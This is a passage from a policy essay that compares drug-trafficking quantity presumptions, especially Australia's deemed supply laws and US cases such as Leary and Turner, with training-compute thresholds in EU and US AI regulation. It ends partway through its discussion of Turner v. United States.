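# Drug Quantity Presumptions as a Precedent for Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation

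## How a measured quantity becomes a legal presumption

A threshold quantity is a fixed amount above which the law attaches a consequence. Such thresholds are common in drug law. In many countries, a person who carries more than a set number of grams of heroin or cannabis can be treated as a trafficker, even if nobody saw a sale. Since 2023, regulators in the United States and the European Union have used similar rules for artificial intelligence, placing extra duties on a developer when the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model passes a fixed total. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), who study loopholes in these rules, describe this count as a proxy for identifying potentially dangerous models.

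Legislators use drug weight as a proxy for intent to sell, and the number of computing operations as a proxy for an AI system's capacity to do harm. In both fields, they chose numbers they could obtain in place of the facts they cared about. Police and courts have decades of experience with the results in drug cases, while experience in AI goes back only a few years. No published work appears to compare the two kinds of threshold, so the comparison here draws on two separate literatures.

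### Why legislators settle for a proxy

The United Nations' 1988 convention on drug trafficking obliges states to punish intentional trafficking, so a prosecutor has to show what the accused meant to do with the drugs. This is hard because police catch very few people in the act of supply, as Harris (2011) observes in *Conviction by Numbers*, a briefing on drug thresholds. Courts therefore have to infer the intention from other evidence, such as digital scales, a client list or a lot of cash. Article 3(3) of the convention allows but does not oblige them to infer it from "objective factual circumstances", according to *The role of the quantity in the prosecution of drug offences* (2003), a survey by the EU's drug monitoring centre, the EMCDDA.

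Weight is the most convenient of those circumstances. A police officer can put a bag on a scale, and the result does not depend on who the officer is or what the suspect looks like. Harris says the main attraction is saving time and money, but consistency matters too. In the United Kingdom, where courts weigh all the evidence, she reports that black people were more likely than white people to be drawn in at every stage of the criminal process for drug offences. A fixed number leaves less room for unequal treatment but does not eliminate it. Harris also cites reports of Mexican police who threatened to write down a larger amount unless the suspect paid a bribe.

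At a 2011 seminar in Lisbon organised by the Transnational Institute, a research group in Amsterdam, participants compared drug thresholds with drink-driving limits (TNI 2011). Drink-driving has a single limit, which the police can enforce and the public seems to accept. But the comparison makes drug thresholds look better justified than they are, because alcohol in the blood causes the bad driving that the limit exists to prevent, while having a large quantity of drugs is only more common among dealers and doesn't cause anyone to become one.

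Dangerous capability in an AI model is at least as hard to establish as intent. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed in existing ones. A legislator cannot easily write a test for an ability nobody has seen. The European Commission (2025) faced a milder version of this problem when it wrote guidelines for developers on which models count as "general-purpose" under the EU's AI Act, meaning able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. It concluded that a precise list of the required capabilities was not feasible. It instead used training compute, the total number of operations used in training, because developers can estimate it fairly easily, though it called this measure "an imperfect proxy".

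Compute has the further advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a capability test requires an existing model, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The drug case is different because a dealer already has the intention when the police weigh the drugs, while a regulator who asks about a planned model is asking about something that does not exist yet.

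The Institute for Law & AI says a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and should correlate with the risk the policy addresses. Drug weight and compute can both be measured, but whether they correlate with risk is a separate, empirical question, and measuring them more precisely does not strengthen the correlation. Precision also doesn't determine where the threshold should be set. Harris found that Mexico drew its line between possession and supply at 0.5 grams of cocaine and Austria at 15. Lithuania allowed ten times as much cocaine as heroin by weight, while the Czech Republic allowed less cocaine than heroin. Local habits can't plausibly explain such large differences, and Harris concludes that something is wrong with the maths.

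### What happens to evidence on the other side

Statutory presumptions allowed this kind of substitution long before either sort of threshold existed. Duane's *The Constitutionality of Irrebuttable Presumptions* quotes a Virginia court as saying that such a presumption "makes the proof of one particular fact presumptive evidence of another fact". The case concerned Virginia's workers' compensation rules, under which a firefighter who proved that he had certain illnesses did not also have to prove that the job had caused them.

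How much a presumption matters depends on what a court does with evidence pointing the other way, and here thresholds come in three strengths.

An indicative threshold is the weakest kind, because exceeding it is only one piece of evidence that the decision-maker weighs with the rest. The Commission uses one to decide whether a model is general-purpose. It is set at 10^23 training operations for models that generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 10^24 operations to train but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

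A rebuttable presumption treats a fact as established unless the person concerned shows otherwise. Australia's "deemed supply" laws, for example, treat anyone holding a set quantity of a drug as a supplier until that person proves a different purpose. The AI Act also creates a rebuttable presumption, which applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

With an irrebuttable threshold, exceeding the amount is conclusive, and the court hears no evidence to the contrary. Drink-driving limits are the familiar example, because a driver over the limit cannot defend himself by proving that he drove safely. Such rules are rarely used to separate drug users from traffickers. The EMCDDA found none in the 16 countries it covered in 2003, and the TNI seminar named one, Slovakia, in 2011.

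Sources use different terms for roughly the same distinctions. TNI uses "indicative", "presumptive" and "binding". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Article III. Presumptions*, part of the state's rules of evidence, distinguishes an inference, which the judge or jury may draw, from a presumption, which they must draw until someone rebuts it, and from a conclusive presumption, which they must accept however strong the opposing evidence.

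A rebuttable presumption in a criminal case usually comes with a reverse onus, a rule that makes the accused, not the prosecution, prove a point. Harris quotes an example from a United Nations model drug law. If someone grows more than a prescribed quantity of cannabis plants, the court must presume that the grower did not intend them for personal use unless the grower satisfies the court otherwise. The UN drafters advised countries to check that their constitutions allowed such clauses before adopting them.

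"Ipso jure" means "by the law itself", according to the legal dictionary definition that FindLaw's *Ipso Jure* reproduces. A consequence arises ipso jure when no official has to make a finding first. Under the AI Act, for instance, a model falls into the most heavily regulated class as soon as it has the capabilities the Act describes, even if the Commission has not made a decision. Such a consequence is not necessarily irrebuttable, though the two ideas are easy to confuse. It applies unless and until someone entitled to disprove the underlying fact does so.

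Harris thinks drug thresholds should only ever be indicative, because anything stronger conflicts with the presumption of innocence. Most of the discussion in Lisbon went the same way. Participants quickly set aside binding thresholds as having too many unintended consequences, and some complained that presumptive thresholds push aside other evidence that matters more than weight. However, this position tends to understate a drawback of indicative thresholds. If the court must consider all the evidence anyway, the threshold saves it much less work, and saving work was the main reason for having one.

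A presumption that is rebuttable by statute can also be nearly impossible to rebut in practice, especially for a defendant with no money or witnesses. Mexico's thresholds were formally rebuttable, but Harris reports that courts rarely overturned the presumption and that the prisons were full of users. The thresholds were also badly out of line with the market, since the limit for cocaine was half a gram and street deals commonly involved a gram.

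### Two kinds of error

Any threshold set on a proxy will be over-inclusive, catching cases the rule was not meant for, and under-inclusive, missing cases it was meant for.

Drug users can exceed the threshold for reasons other than dealing. TNI lists buying in bulk to avoid repeated contact with criminals, medical use that makes it hard to get to the market often, and high tolerance from heavy use. Dealers who know the law can avoid the presumption by carrying less. According to the EMCDDA, Denmark passed what became known as the "pusher legislation" in 1997 because professional dealers were avoiding serious penalties by carrying very small amounts.

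Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. According to the EMCDDA, a low drug threshold may send users to prison as traffickers, while a high one may let dealers operate with little interference. Heim and Koessler make the same point about compute thresholds, which may cover harmless models if set low and miss risky ones if set high.

How bad the errors are depends on more than the threshold, as an invented example shows. Suppose police find 800 users and 200 dealers carrying a certain drug, and 10% of the users and 60% of the dealers have more than the threshold quantity. Then 80 users and 120 dealers are over the threshold. A rule that presumes all 200 of them to be dealers is right 60% of the time and misses the other 80 dealers.

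Suppose the dealers respond to the threshold by carrying less, so that only 30% of them exceed it. The users don't change their habits, perhaps because they have never heard of the threshold. There are still 80 users over the line but now only 60 dealers, so the presumption is right 43% of the time. Most of the people it catches are now users, even though the law hasn't changed.

The mix of people matters just as much. If the original habits hold but the police search more widely, so that the 1,000 people include 950 users and 50 dealers, then 95 users and 30 dealers are over the threshold.

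| Invented case | Users over the line | Dealers over the line | Presumption right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 users, 200 dealers | 80 | 120 | 60% |
| Same people, dealers carry less | 80 | 60 | 43% |
| 950 users, 50 dealers, original habits | 95 | 30 | 24% |

In general, if b is the share of dealers among everyone found with the drug, d the share of dealers over the line and u the share of users over it, the presumption is right in this fraction of cases:

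b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × u)

A legislator who sets the threshold has some control over d and u until people adapt, but none over b, which depends on whom the police stop.

If the threshold is irrebuttable, all 80 users in the first row count as dealers. If it is rebuttable, and half of those users persuade the court while no dealer does, 40 users still count as dealers alongside the 120 actual dealers, so the rule is right 75% of the time. Rebuttal can therefore correct many of the rule's errors, provided that innocent people are better at proving their innocence than guilty people are at faking it.

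Real figures of this kind are scarce. Hughes, Ritter and colleagues (2014), in *Australian threshold quantities for 'drug trafficking'*, cite an American study by Sevigny and Caulkins in which 11.9% of federal and 15.6% of state prisoners serving time for trafficking in 1997 said they had only used or possessed drugs in the period around their conviction. Prisoners have reasons to say this, and the figures cover trafficking convictions in general, whether or not quantity played a part. But they suggest that the problem occurs in real cases. Nobody can fill in the table for AI, because even a rough value for b is missing. Heim and Koessler describe high uncertainty about how much risk comes with any given amount of training compute.

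### Counting operations

AI compute thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations, not the number per second, which is often abbreviated as FLOPS. Heim and Koessler cite the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take around 53,000 chips. Real training runs need more because chips are idle much of the time until data arrives. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation between 20% and 60%.

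One way to estimate training compute is therefore to multiply the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed and the utilisation. The other way needs no knowledge of the hardware. A language model contains a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

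C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula omits some computation that grows with text length, but the resulting error is small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. They add that some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and that for these models the formula should count only the active parameters.

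The Commission used both methods to justify its 10^23 threshold, applying them to eight unnamed models of very roughly a billion parameters each. The results ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The largest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, had the lowest total, and a model with 600 million parameters had a higher one because its developer had trained it on about eleven times as much text. Publishing this arithmetic puts the Commission ahead of most drug legislators, whose methods Hughes and colleagues call largely ad hoc and non-transparent. The arithmetic shows how much compute is usually used to train a model of about a billion parameters, but the Commission assumed, following the preamble to the Act, that this size is enough to make a model general-purpose.

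If a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens instead raises the estimate to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The additional 13% of text probably makes little difference to what the model can do.

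The difference is also smaller than the error the Commission tolerates. It accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate within 30%. For an estimate of 9 × 10^24, that range runs from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, which includes the 10^25 threshold. Drug courts have a similar problem. TNI notes that cannabis resin loses water over time and often weighs less at trial than it did at arrest.

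## Australia's deemed supply laws and the drug users they catch

Australia has nine criminal jurisdictions: six states, two territories and the federal Commonwealth. Eight of them have deemed supply laws, under which anyone holding the trafficable quantity of a drug, the lowest of several thresholds, must prove that it was not for supply. Australian researchers have measured how many drug users hold that much, and court records show what happened to two who never tried to prove their drugs were not for supply.

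### Why ministers reversed the burden of proof

In 1969 a new national committee on drugs proposed that the law treat anyone found with more than a specified quantity of a drug as a trafficker. Australian parliaments adopted the idea between 1970 and 1976, according to *Deemed Supply in Australian Drug Trafficking Laws*, by Caitlin Hughes, Nicholas Cowdery and Alison Ritter. Hughes and Ritter study drug policy at the University of New South Wales. All three oppose the rule, which Cowdery once enforced as the state's Director of Public Prosecutions.

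Ministers gave two reasons for reversing the burden of proof. Harry Jago, the health minister of New South Wales, told his parliament in 1970 that police were catching known pedlars with drugs on them but could charge them only with possession, because nobody could prove the drugs were for sale. The second reason was the seriousness of the threat. Jago admitted that fair-minded people might find the reversal repugnant, but he called drug peddling "a desperate situation demanding desperate measures". Donald Chipp, the federal customs minister, argued in 1971 that the community needed the maximum protection from people who promoted drug abuse for profit.

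Neither minister said much about users who might hold a large amount for themselves, and few of their colleagues asked about them. Jago told parliament he was delighted that the reverse onus had come up only once in the whole debate.

Queensland was the exception, eventually abandoning deemed supply. When the government there proposed it in March 1971, an opposition member named Bennett replied that the problem was a shortage of police, and that with more officers the state would not need to reverse the burden of proof in any bill. The government passed the law anyway. In 1985 it drafted a new drugs act that kept the presumption, and this time the Bar Association, the Law Society, the Council for Civil Liberties and the opposition all attacked it. The government rewrote the bill heavily, and the resulting Drugs Misuse Act 1986 had no deemed supply provision. Hughes and colleagues think the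 lawyers' hostility was a key reason, but they can't be sure because many of the submissions are still not public.

Queensland still punishes by weight, however. Hughes and colleagues noted in a 2014 study that possessing more than a prescribed quantity there carries the same penalties as trafficking, up to 25 years in prison. Queensland gave up only the inference about intent, so prosecutors must prove trafficking with evidence such as scales, multiple bags and telephone records.

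### Section 29, step by step

In New South Wales, the rule is section 29 of the Drug Misuse and Trafficking Act 1985. The prosecution must first prove that the accused possessed at least the trafficable quantity of a prohibited drug. That quantity is 3 grams for heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine, 300 grams for cannabis leaf, and 0.75 grams for MDMA, the drug in ecstasy pills.

These weights include anything mixed into the drug, as Gregoire and Nedim explain in *NSW Drug Supply Offences, Deemed Supply and the Overturning of the Clark*. Three grams of heavily diluted heroin therefore count the same as 3 grams of pure heroin. An average ecstasy pill weighs 0.29 grams, so three pills exceed the threshold.

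Once the prosecution has proved possession and weight, the law treats the drugs as held for supply. The accused can avoid a supply conviction by proving that a doctor prescribed the drug or that they had it for a purpose other than supply. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, according to the law firm NGM's *Supply Prohibited Drug Charges*, so the accused's account must be more likely than not to be true.

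Under section 29, the accused has to show that personal use was more likely than not. That is an easier standard than the prosecution's "beyond reasonable doubt", but putting it on the accused changes the outcome of close cases. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 40% chance that a man with 4 grams of heroin meant to use all of it himself. In an ordinary supply trial, the jury would have to acquit him of supply because 40% is a very large doubt. Under section 29, it has to convict him because the chance of personal use is below 50%.

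The accused must also disprove supply in a broad sense. Under guidance for New South Wales judges, which Hughes and colleagues quote, the accused must prove that they had the drug for a purpose other than giving or providing it to somebody else. A woman who buys four pills to share with a friend can't honestly prove this, even if she makes no money. The presumption is legally correct in her case, but she is very different from the pedlars whom Jago described to parliament.

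The presumption raises the maximum prison term for a user caught with 3 grams of heroin from two years for possession to 15 years for supply. For cannabis, the maximum for supply is 10 years. These higher maximums apply when a higher court hears the case on indictment. In a Local Court, the maximum prison term is two years for either offence, but the maximum fine for supply is five times that for possession, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Drug Misuse and Trafficking Act 1985*, a summary of offences and penalties.

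Maximum sentences are a poor guide to what courts usually impose. *Evaluating Australian drug trafficking thresholds* (Hughes, Ritter and colleagues, 2014) gives figures on actual sentences from Victoria's sentencing council. In the four years to mid-2008, 3.4% of people sentenced for possession in Victoria received a custodial sentence. For trafficking in less than a commercial quantity, 21.6% of those sentenced in the lower courts went straight into custody, as did 59% in the higher courts over a slightly longer period. Many of these traffickers really were dealers, so the gap doesn't measure how much the presumption raises a user's risk of custody. But it gives some idea of how much it can matter whether the charge is possession or trafficking.

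Until 2017, New South Wales judges also had to impose full-time prison for substantial supply unless the circumstances were exceptional, under a principle from a 1990 case. Gregoire and Nedim report that the state's Court of Criminal Appeal abandoned this principle because judges must consider the alternatives to prison first.

### What users buy and take

The main test of the thresholds is a 2014 study by Hughes, Ritter, Cowdery and Benjamin Phillips, which compared the trafficable quantities in all six states with what drug users reported taking and buying. If users rarely hold a trafficable quantity for themselves, the presumption will rarely hurt them.

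Hughes and colleagues used data from three surveys. Two were based on interviews in 2011, one with 868 people who regularly injected drugs and the other with 693 regular ecstasy users. The people who injected drugs were mostly heroin users, and 79% were unemployed. The ecstasy users had an average age of 24. To include people who use drugs less often, the researchers added the 2010 national household survey of more than 26,000 people, of whom 3,523 had used an illegal drug in the previous year.

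They used two measures. The first was the amount a person took in one session, meaning a continuous period of use without sleep, which gave a minimum for what that person might reasonably possess. The surveys of regular users asked about both a typical session and a heavy one in the previous six months, while the household survey asked only about typical sessions. The second measure was the amount a person bought at their most recent purchase, which only the two surveys of regular users recorded.

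Many answers were in pills or other street units, which the researchers converted into grams. Six experts checked the largest amounts for plausibility, and the team excluded claims such as using 20 grams of heroin in one session, which would be toxic.

Including dealers would have made users' purchases look bigger than they were, so before analysing the purchase data the researchers excluded everyone who admitted dealing for cash profit in the previous month. This removed 27% of the injecting sample and 28% of the ecstasy sample.

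Most typical amounts were below the thresholds. The median heroin user took 0.2 to 0.3 grams in a typical session, while the trafficable quantity ranged from 2 to 25 grams depending on the state. Even in a heavy session, only 4.2% of regular heroin users in Western Australia, 4.6% in New South Wales and 11.3% in Victoria took at least the threshold amount. No cannabis users took a trafficable quantity in a session, and their largest purchase exceeded the threshold in only one state.

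For MDMA, by contrast, 57% of regular users in New South Wales had bought more than the trafficable quantity in their most recent purchase, compared with 31% in South Australia and 19% in Western Australia. The median MDMA purchase exceeded the New South Wales threshold.

| State | MDMA threshold (g) | Users with purchase data | Median last purchase (g) | Largest last purchase (g) | Share over the threshold |
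|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 0.75 | 42 | 1.02 | 14.5 | 57% |
| South Australia | 2 | 48 | 1.16 | 29 | 31% |
| Western Australia | 2 | 26 | 1.0 | 29 | 19% |
| Victoria | 3 | 61 | 1.16 | 58 | 3–6.5% |
| Queensland | about 9.6 | 78 | 1.16 | 29 | 3–6.5% |
| Tasmania | 10 | 63 | 0.87 | 29 | 3–6.5% |

Similarly, 80% of regular MDMA users in New South Wales took more than the trafficable quantity in a heavy session, compared with 30% in South Australia and 18% in Western Australia.

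### Why the state matters more than the user

The median purchases in the table are similar, with typical users in both Tasmania and New South Wales buying about three pills. But Tasmania's threshold was more than 13 times as high, so the same purchase made someone a presumed supplier in Sydney and was far below the threshold in Hobart. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the state was the biggest determinant of a user's risk. They could not find out why Tasmania's threshold quantities were so much larger than those elsewhere.

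A threshold much lower than Tasmania's can still make a difference. Victoria's was 3 grams, only a gram more than South Australia's, yet far fewer Victorian users exceeded it. One possible reason is that people buy pills in round numbers. Ten pills weigh about 2.9 grams, which is over South Australia's threshold but just under Victoria's.

Queensland's threshold is harder to judge because it counts only the pure drug. Two grams of pure MDMA, the legal threshold, came to about 9.6 grams of the mixture on sale in 2010–11, when the median purity was around 21%, but only about 2.5 grams of the purest mixture police had seized. Buyers rarely know the purity, so a Queensland user may be unable to tell whether he is over the threshold.

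These shares can go into the formula for how often a presumption is right. The calculation assumes that police find people holding what they last bought, and that every MDMA dealer in New South Wales is over the 0.75-gram line. Because 57% of users are over it too, the presumption is right more often than wrong only if dealers make up more than 36% of the people found with the drug. In a state where 5% of users are over the line, dealers need to make up only about 9% of those found, even if half of the dealers there stay below the line. The higher line makes the presumption much more reliable, but the presumption then doesn't apply to half of the dealers.

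The 57% figure represents 24 of 42 people. If they had been a random sample, the usual margin of error would run from roughly 42% to 71%, but the survey recruited them through music stores, websites and the entertainment press. The Western Australian figure represents five of 26 people, which is too few to conclude much from the difference between that state and South Australia, which had the same threshold.

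The study's definition of a user is also a problem. The researchers excluded people who sold for profit but kept those who shared with friends, which the law treats as supply. The largest purchase in Victoria was 58 grams (200 pills), and Hughes and colleagues accept that the biggest purchases may have been for sharing. Some people over the threshold were therefore legally suppliers, and others may have lied about dealing.

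Other gaps lower the estimate. The surveys recorded only each user's last purchase, so they missed the larger amounts users sometimes buy to stock up. Tasmania's result may also be too low, because the full report's purchase table compares Tasmanian MDMA purchases with a threshold of 25 grams, but the state's threshold was 10 grams.

The study counted people who could have triggered the presumption, not people whom police caught or courts convicted. It shows that the New South Wales MDMA threshold fails to separate regular users from dealers, but nobody appears to have established how many users went to prison as a result.

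### Users who never tried to rebut

Two appeal cases show how a rebuttable presumption can become irrebuttable in practice. Police in New South Wales arrested Masri with 13.2 grams of MDMA. He consistently told his lawyer that the drugs were all for his own use, which would have defeated the supply charge if he could prove it. The lawyer told him that this made no difference to his guilt. Masri pleaded guilty and received a sentence of one year and nine months.

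His story was possible, since the amount was about 45 pills and one self-declared non-dealer in the New South Wales survey had bought 50. A court might still have disbelieved him, but his plea meant no court had to decide.

The Western Australian case *Price v Davies* was very similar. The accused had grown 47 cannabis plants, well over the limit of 25. He said he used the drug for pain from a spinal injury at work, and grew it to avoid buying three to four ounces a week. His lawyer warned him that a trial would be expensive and that he would lose because of the number of plants. He pleaded guilty, was sentenced to 18 months, and learned only in prison that the advice was wrong.

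Hughes and colleagues call both cases clear miscarriages of justice. Two cases in several decades is not many, but people who plead guilty on bad advice and never find out it was bad do not appeal, so the published judgments cannot show whether the true number is small or much higher.

Rebutting the presumption would have been hard even with good legal advice. Dealing leaves evidence such as customers and messages, but someone who intends to take all his drugs himself may have little to offer except his word. The users most likely to be near the threshold are often poor and unemployed, as Hughes and colleagues point out, and some buy in bulk because they can't afford to buy often. They would struggle to pay for a contested trial. Most trafficking cases also go to the magistrates' courts, where there is no jury.

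Prosecutors correct some of the errors. In New South Wales they sometimes reduce a deemed supply charge to possession when they doubt they could prove supply in a contested hearing, and in Cowdery's experience the law increased the pressure to do so. This spares some users, but the outcome then depends on whether a prosecutor is willing to depart from the rule parliament wrote. Jago had wanted the rule because police and prosecutors could not prove what they suspected, yet in these cases prosecutors still have to judge intent, and they do so without a court.

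Appeal courts have been stricter about extending the presumption. In *Krakouer v The Queen* (1998), a Western Australian jury had convicted a man of attempting to possess 5.3 kilograms of methamphetamine with intent to supply it. The trial judge had told the jurors they could presume the intent because, if the attempt had succeeded, the man would have possessed far more than the threshold quantity and the law would have deemed him a supplier.

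The High Court, Australia's highest, rejected this. The statute applied the presumption to a person who has the drug in his possession, which excludes someone who has only tried to get it. Justice McHugh wrote that without possession the deeming provision "has no work to do". With 5.3 kilograms at issue, a jury might well have inferred the intent without the presumption, but the prosecution still had to persuade it, and the judge had removed that requirement. Courts have since refused to let prosecutors add up small amounts that a user held at different times, or combine deemed supply with a separate presumption of possession.

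### Changing the quantities and keeping the rule

Governments have mostly responded to complaints about deemed supply by changing the threshold quantities. New South Wales did so in 1988, after sentencing data showed a rapid rise in minor drug cases in the higher courts and police experts said that the thresholds were capturing users. The government acknowledged "manifest problems in their original design" and revised the quantities for more than 100 substances, raising the threshold for heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine from 2 grams to 3.

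The reform also made parts of the law harsher. According to the explanatory note to the NSW Parliament's *Drug Misuse and Trafficking (Amendment) Bill 1988* (1988), the bill raised the quantities at the bottom of the scale and lowered those further up. The old "commercial quantity" became a "large commercial quantity" with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment, and the new commercial quantity was considerably smaller. The bill left section 29 unchanged.

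The revision also didn't produce a consistent scale. At 2010–11 street prices, a trafficable quantity of MDMA in New South Wales was worth about $71, while a trafficable quantity of heroin was worth nearly 14 times as much. Both carried the same maximum sentence of 15 years. Yet of the five drugs Hughes and colleagues studied, MDMA was the least harmful and heroin the most harmful, according to the expert ranking they used.

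In 2011 the justice department of the Australian Capital Territory, the small territory around Canberra, commissioned Hughes and Ritter to test the territory's thresholds against evidence on use, purchases, prices and harm. They found that users could take or buy more than twice the trafficable quantity of some drugs. They also found that the uniform national quantities the territory was considering would put users at greater risk, particularly users of methamphetamine. The territory changed its quantities by regulation in 2014 but kept the presumption. Hughes and colleagues cite the change as a rare case of thresholds based on evidence.

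The uniform quantities came from the Model Criminal Code, a template that officials had written for every Australian jurisdiction. The code set the threshold at 2 grams for heroin, methamphetamine, cocaine and MDMA. By 2014, only South Australia had adopted these quantities. They would have lowered thresholds in most states, but raised New South Wales's low MDMA threshold of 0.75 grams.

In April 2015 the state's new Attorney General, Gabrielle Upton, promised instead to reduce the thresholds for deemed supply, but those for common drugs did not fall. In February 2024 the Judicial Commission of NSW still listed 3 grams for heroin and 0.75 grams for MDMA, and section 29 was still in that month's version of the *Drug Misuse and Trafficking Act 1985* (1985) on AustLII, a free online law library. As of 2026 the rule appears to be the same as when Hughes and her colleagues tested it.

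### What police and prosecutors wanted to keep

In a discussion paper, most members of the committee that drafted the Model Criminal Code recommended against deemed supply, because they thought weakening the presumption of innocence needs a compelling justification when the punishment is so severe. Police and prosecuting authorities objected almost unanimously. The committee reconsidered, and in its 1998 report it called deemed supply "an unavoidable element in effective law enforcement".

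The objections came from those who had to bring the cases, and their concern was reasonable. A street dealer might carry 4 grams of heroin, keep his scales and cash at another address and refuse to talk. Police may be quite sure that he sells drugs but unable to prove it. The presumption turns a possession charge into a supply charge and leaves the accused, who knows most about what the drugs were for, to explain them.

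But the best argument against this is in the same 1998 report, where the committee observed that reversing the burden of proof produces "the highest likelihood of error in the most dubiously marginal area" where the rule is useful. The prosecution does not need a presumption against a major trafficker, because the large quantity and the surrounding circumstances make the intention obvious. The presumption makes a difference mainly for people not far above the threshold, which in New South Wales is three ecstasy pills, and a great many of those people are users.

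The police were probably right that they would lose convictions without the rule, and the committee was right about which ones. Some would be convictions of dealers like the one with the hidden scales, and others of people like Masri, if his account was true. The strength of each side's case depends on the proportions, which neither side seems to have counted. British officials who considered a similar rule expected only a negligible number of cases to depend on it.

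Hughes and colleagues suggest either abolishing the presumption or raising the thresholds above the largest amounts that people hold for personal use. They concede that raising them enough may not be politically feasible, since the threshold for MDMA could be 29 grams, or 100 pills. A dealer who never held more than 99 pills could then do steady business without triggering the presumption. Users' purchases and dealers' stocks overlap so much that no weight will separate them cleanly, which is a good reason to prefer abolition if police can manage without the presumption.

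Hughes and colleagues compared how many "provider" offences, meaning supply rather than use, each state recorded. Queensland, which has no deemed supply law, recorded 3,187. New South Wales recorded 3,268, although it has a much larger population and a presumption that turns some possession cases into supply cases. Provider offences made up 13.5% of all drug offences in Queensland, the lowest share of the six states, but the share was only two percentage points higher in Western Australia, which has a presumption and a low threshold. Tasmania had the highest thresholds and the second-highest share, at 19.2%. Policing differs too much between states for these numbers to prove that deemed supply is useless, but they make it hard to believe that it is necessary.

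## How courts tested the inference from quantity to trafficking

Australia has no national bill of rights, so its judges could limit deemed supply only by reading the statutes narrowly. Judges in the United States, Canada and South Africa could strike down a presumption, but to do so they had to explain what makes a presumption acceptable, and they did not all agree.

### More likely than not

The American test for such presumptions began in cases about guns and illegal distilleries. In *Tot v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court rejected a law that let juries presume that a gun found with a man who had a violent record had come to him from another state, since he might have bought it locally. In two 1965 cases, the Court let juries infer that a person caught at an illegal still was helping to run the business, because hardly anyone else would be there. But it did not let them infer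 that he possessed the still, since a hired labourer would be there too.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the general rule from these cases in *Leary v. United States* (1969). In December 1965, Timothy Leary, a psychologist famous for promoting LSD, left New York to drive to Mexico on holiday with his two children and others. Mexican officials apparently turned them back at the border. U.S. inspectors then found small amounts of marijuana in the car and more in a snuff box his daughter was carrying.

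Federal law punished anyone who transported marijuana knowing it had been smuggled into the country. To spare prosecutors from having to prove that knowledge, Congress had made possession of any amount enough for a conviction, unless the defendant explained the possession to the jury's satisfaction. The jury convicted Leary, and the trial judge provisionally sentenced him to 20 years on this count.

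Congress presumed knowledge of smuggling here, not intent to sell, but the Court's test applies to any criminal presumption. Judges must strike down a presumption unless they can say "with substantial assurance" that the presumed fact is more likely than not to follow from the proved one.

Applied to a presumption of dealing, this means that more than half of the people over the line must be dealers. In the terms of the earlier formula, where b is the share of dealers among everyone found with the drug, and d and u are the shares of dealers and users over the line:

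b × d > (1 − b) × u

In the invented example with 800 users and 200 dealers, the presumption was right 60% of the time, so it would pass. After the dealers started to carry less, the same presumption was right only 43% of the time, so it would fail.

The Court accepted that most marijuana in the United States came from Mexico, partly because federal agents had made about 79% of their seizures, by weight, at ports and borders. But Leary could be convicted only if he knew that his marijuana was foreign, so the Court asked whether most people with marijuana knew where it came from. It considered five ways they could have found out, such as smuggling it themselves, asking the supplier or recognising the taste, and found no good evidence that most of them had learned its origin in any of these ways. Many marijuana smokers had testified to Congress before it passed the law in 1956, but nobody had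 asked them whether they knew where their marijuana came from.

The Court also considered whom the police arrest. Occasional smokers outnumbered regular ones at least three to one and were likely to know less about what they bought. They also seemed to be arrested disproportionately often because they were bad at taking precautions, so the presumption applied most often to the people least likely to have the knowledge it presumed.

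The government argued that it was fair to make a possessor explain where his marijuana came from, since he was the person most likely to know. The Court answered that prosecutors must show that the inference is sound before they can require the defendant to explain anything. The Court also found it irrelevant that Congress might have made possession itself a federal crime, because Congress had not done so and the Court was judging the law as written.

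In a footnote, the justices added that a law based on certain facts is open to challenge once those facts no longer exist, so they also considered evidence from after 1956. Federal marijuana seizures had risen from about 3,400 pounds that year to 61,400 in 1967, and marijuana smoking had spread to college campuses and young professionals. The Court thought that most marijuana was still foreign, so these changes did not decide the case. But under the footnote's reasoning, a presumption that was valid when a legislature passed it can become invalid ten years later.

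### Why heroin passed and cocaine failed

Eight months later, in *Turner v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to two drugs in one man's possession and reached opposite results. Federal agents had stopped a car in New Jersey in June 1967, and a passenger named Turner threw a package on top of a wall. It contained 14.68 grams of a cocaine and sugar mixture, only 5% of which was cocaine. Under the front seat, the agents found 48.25 grams of a heroin mixture in 275 small bags. Turner received ten years for each drug, under a law that let the jury infer from his possession of a drug that he knew it had been smuggled into the country.

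The Court upheld the heroin conviction because practically all heroin in the United States came from abroad. Nobody could lawfully make it domestically, and there was no evidence that anyone in the country was growing opium poppies illegally. Even if thieves had turned all the opium and morphine they stole from legal suppliers into heroin, it would have been less than 1% of the amount smuggled in. Stolen codeine could have raised this to about 2%, but making heroin from codeine produces a stench that would be very hard to hide.

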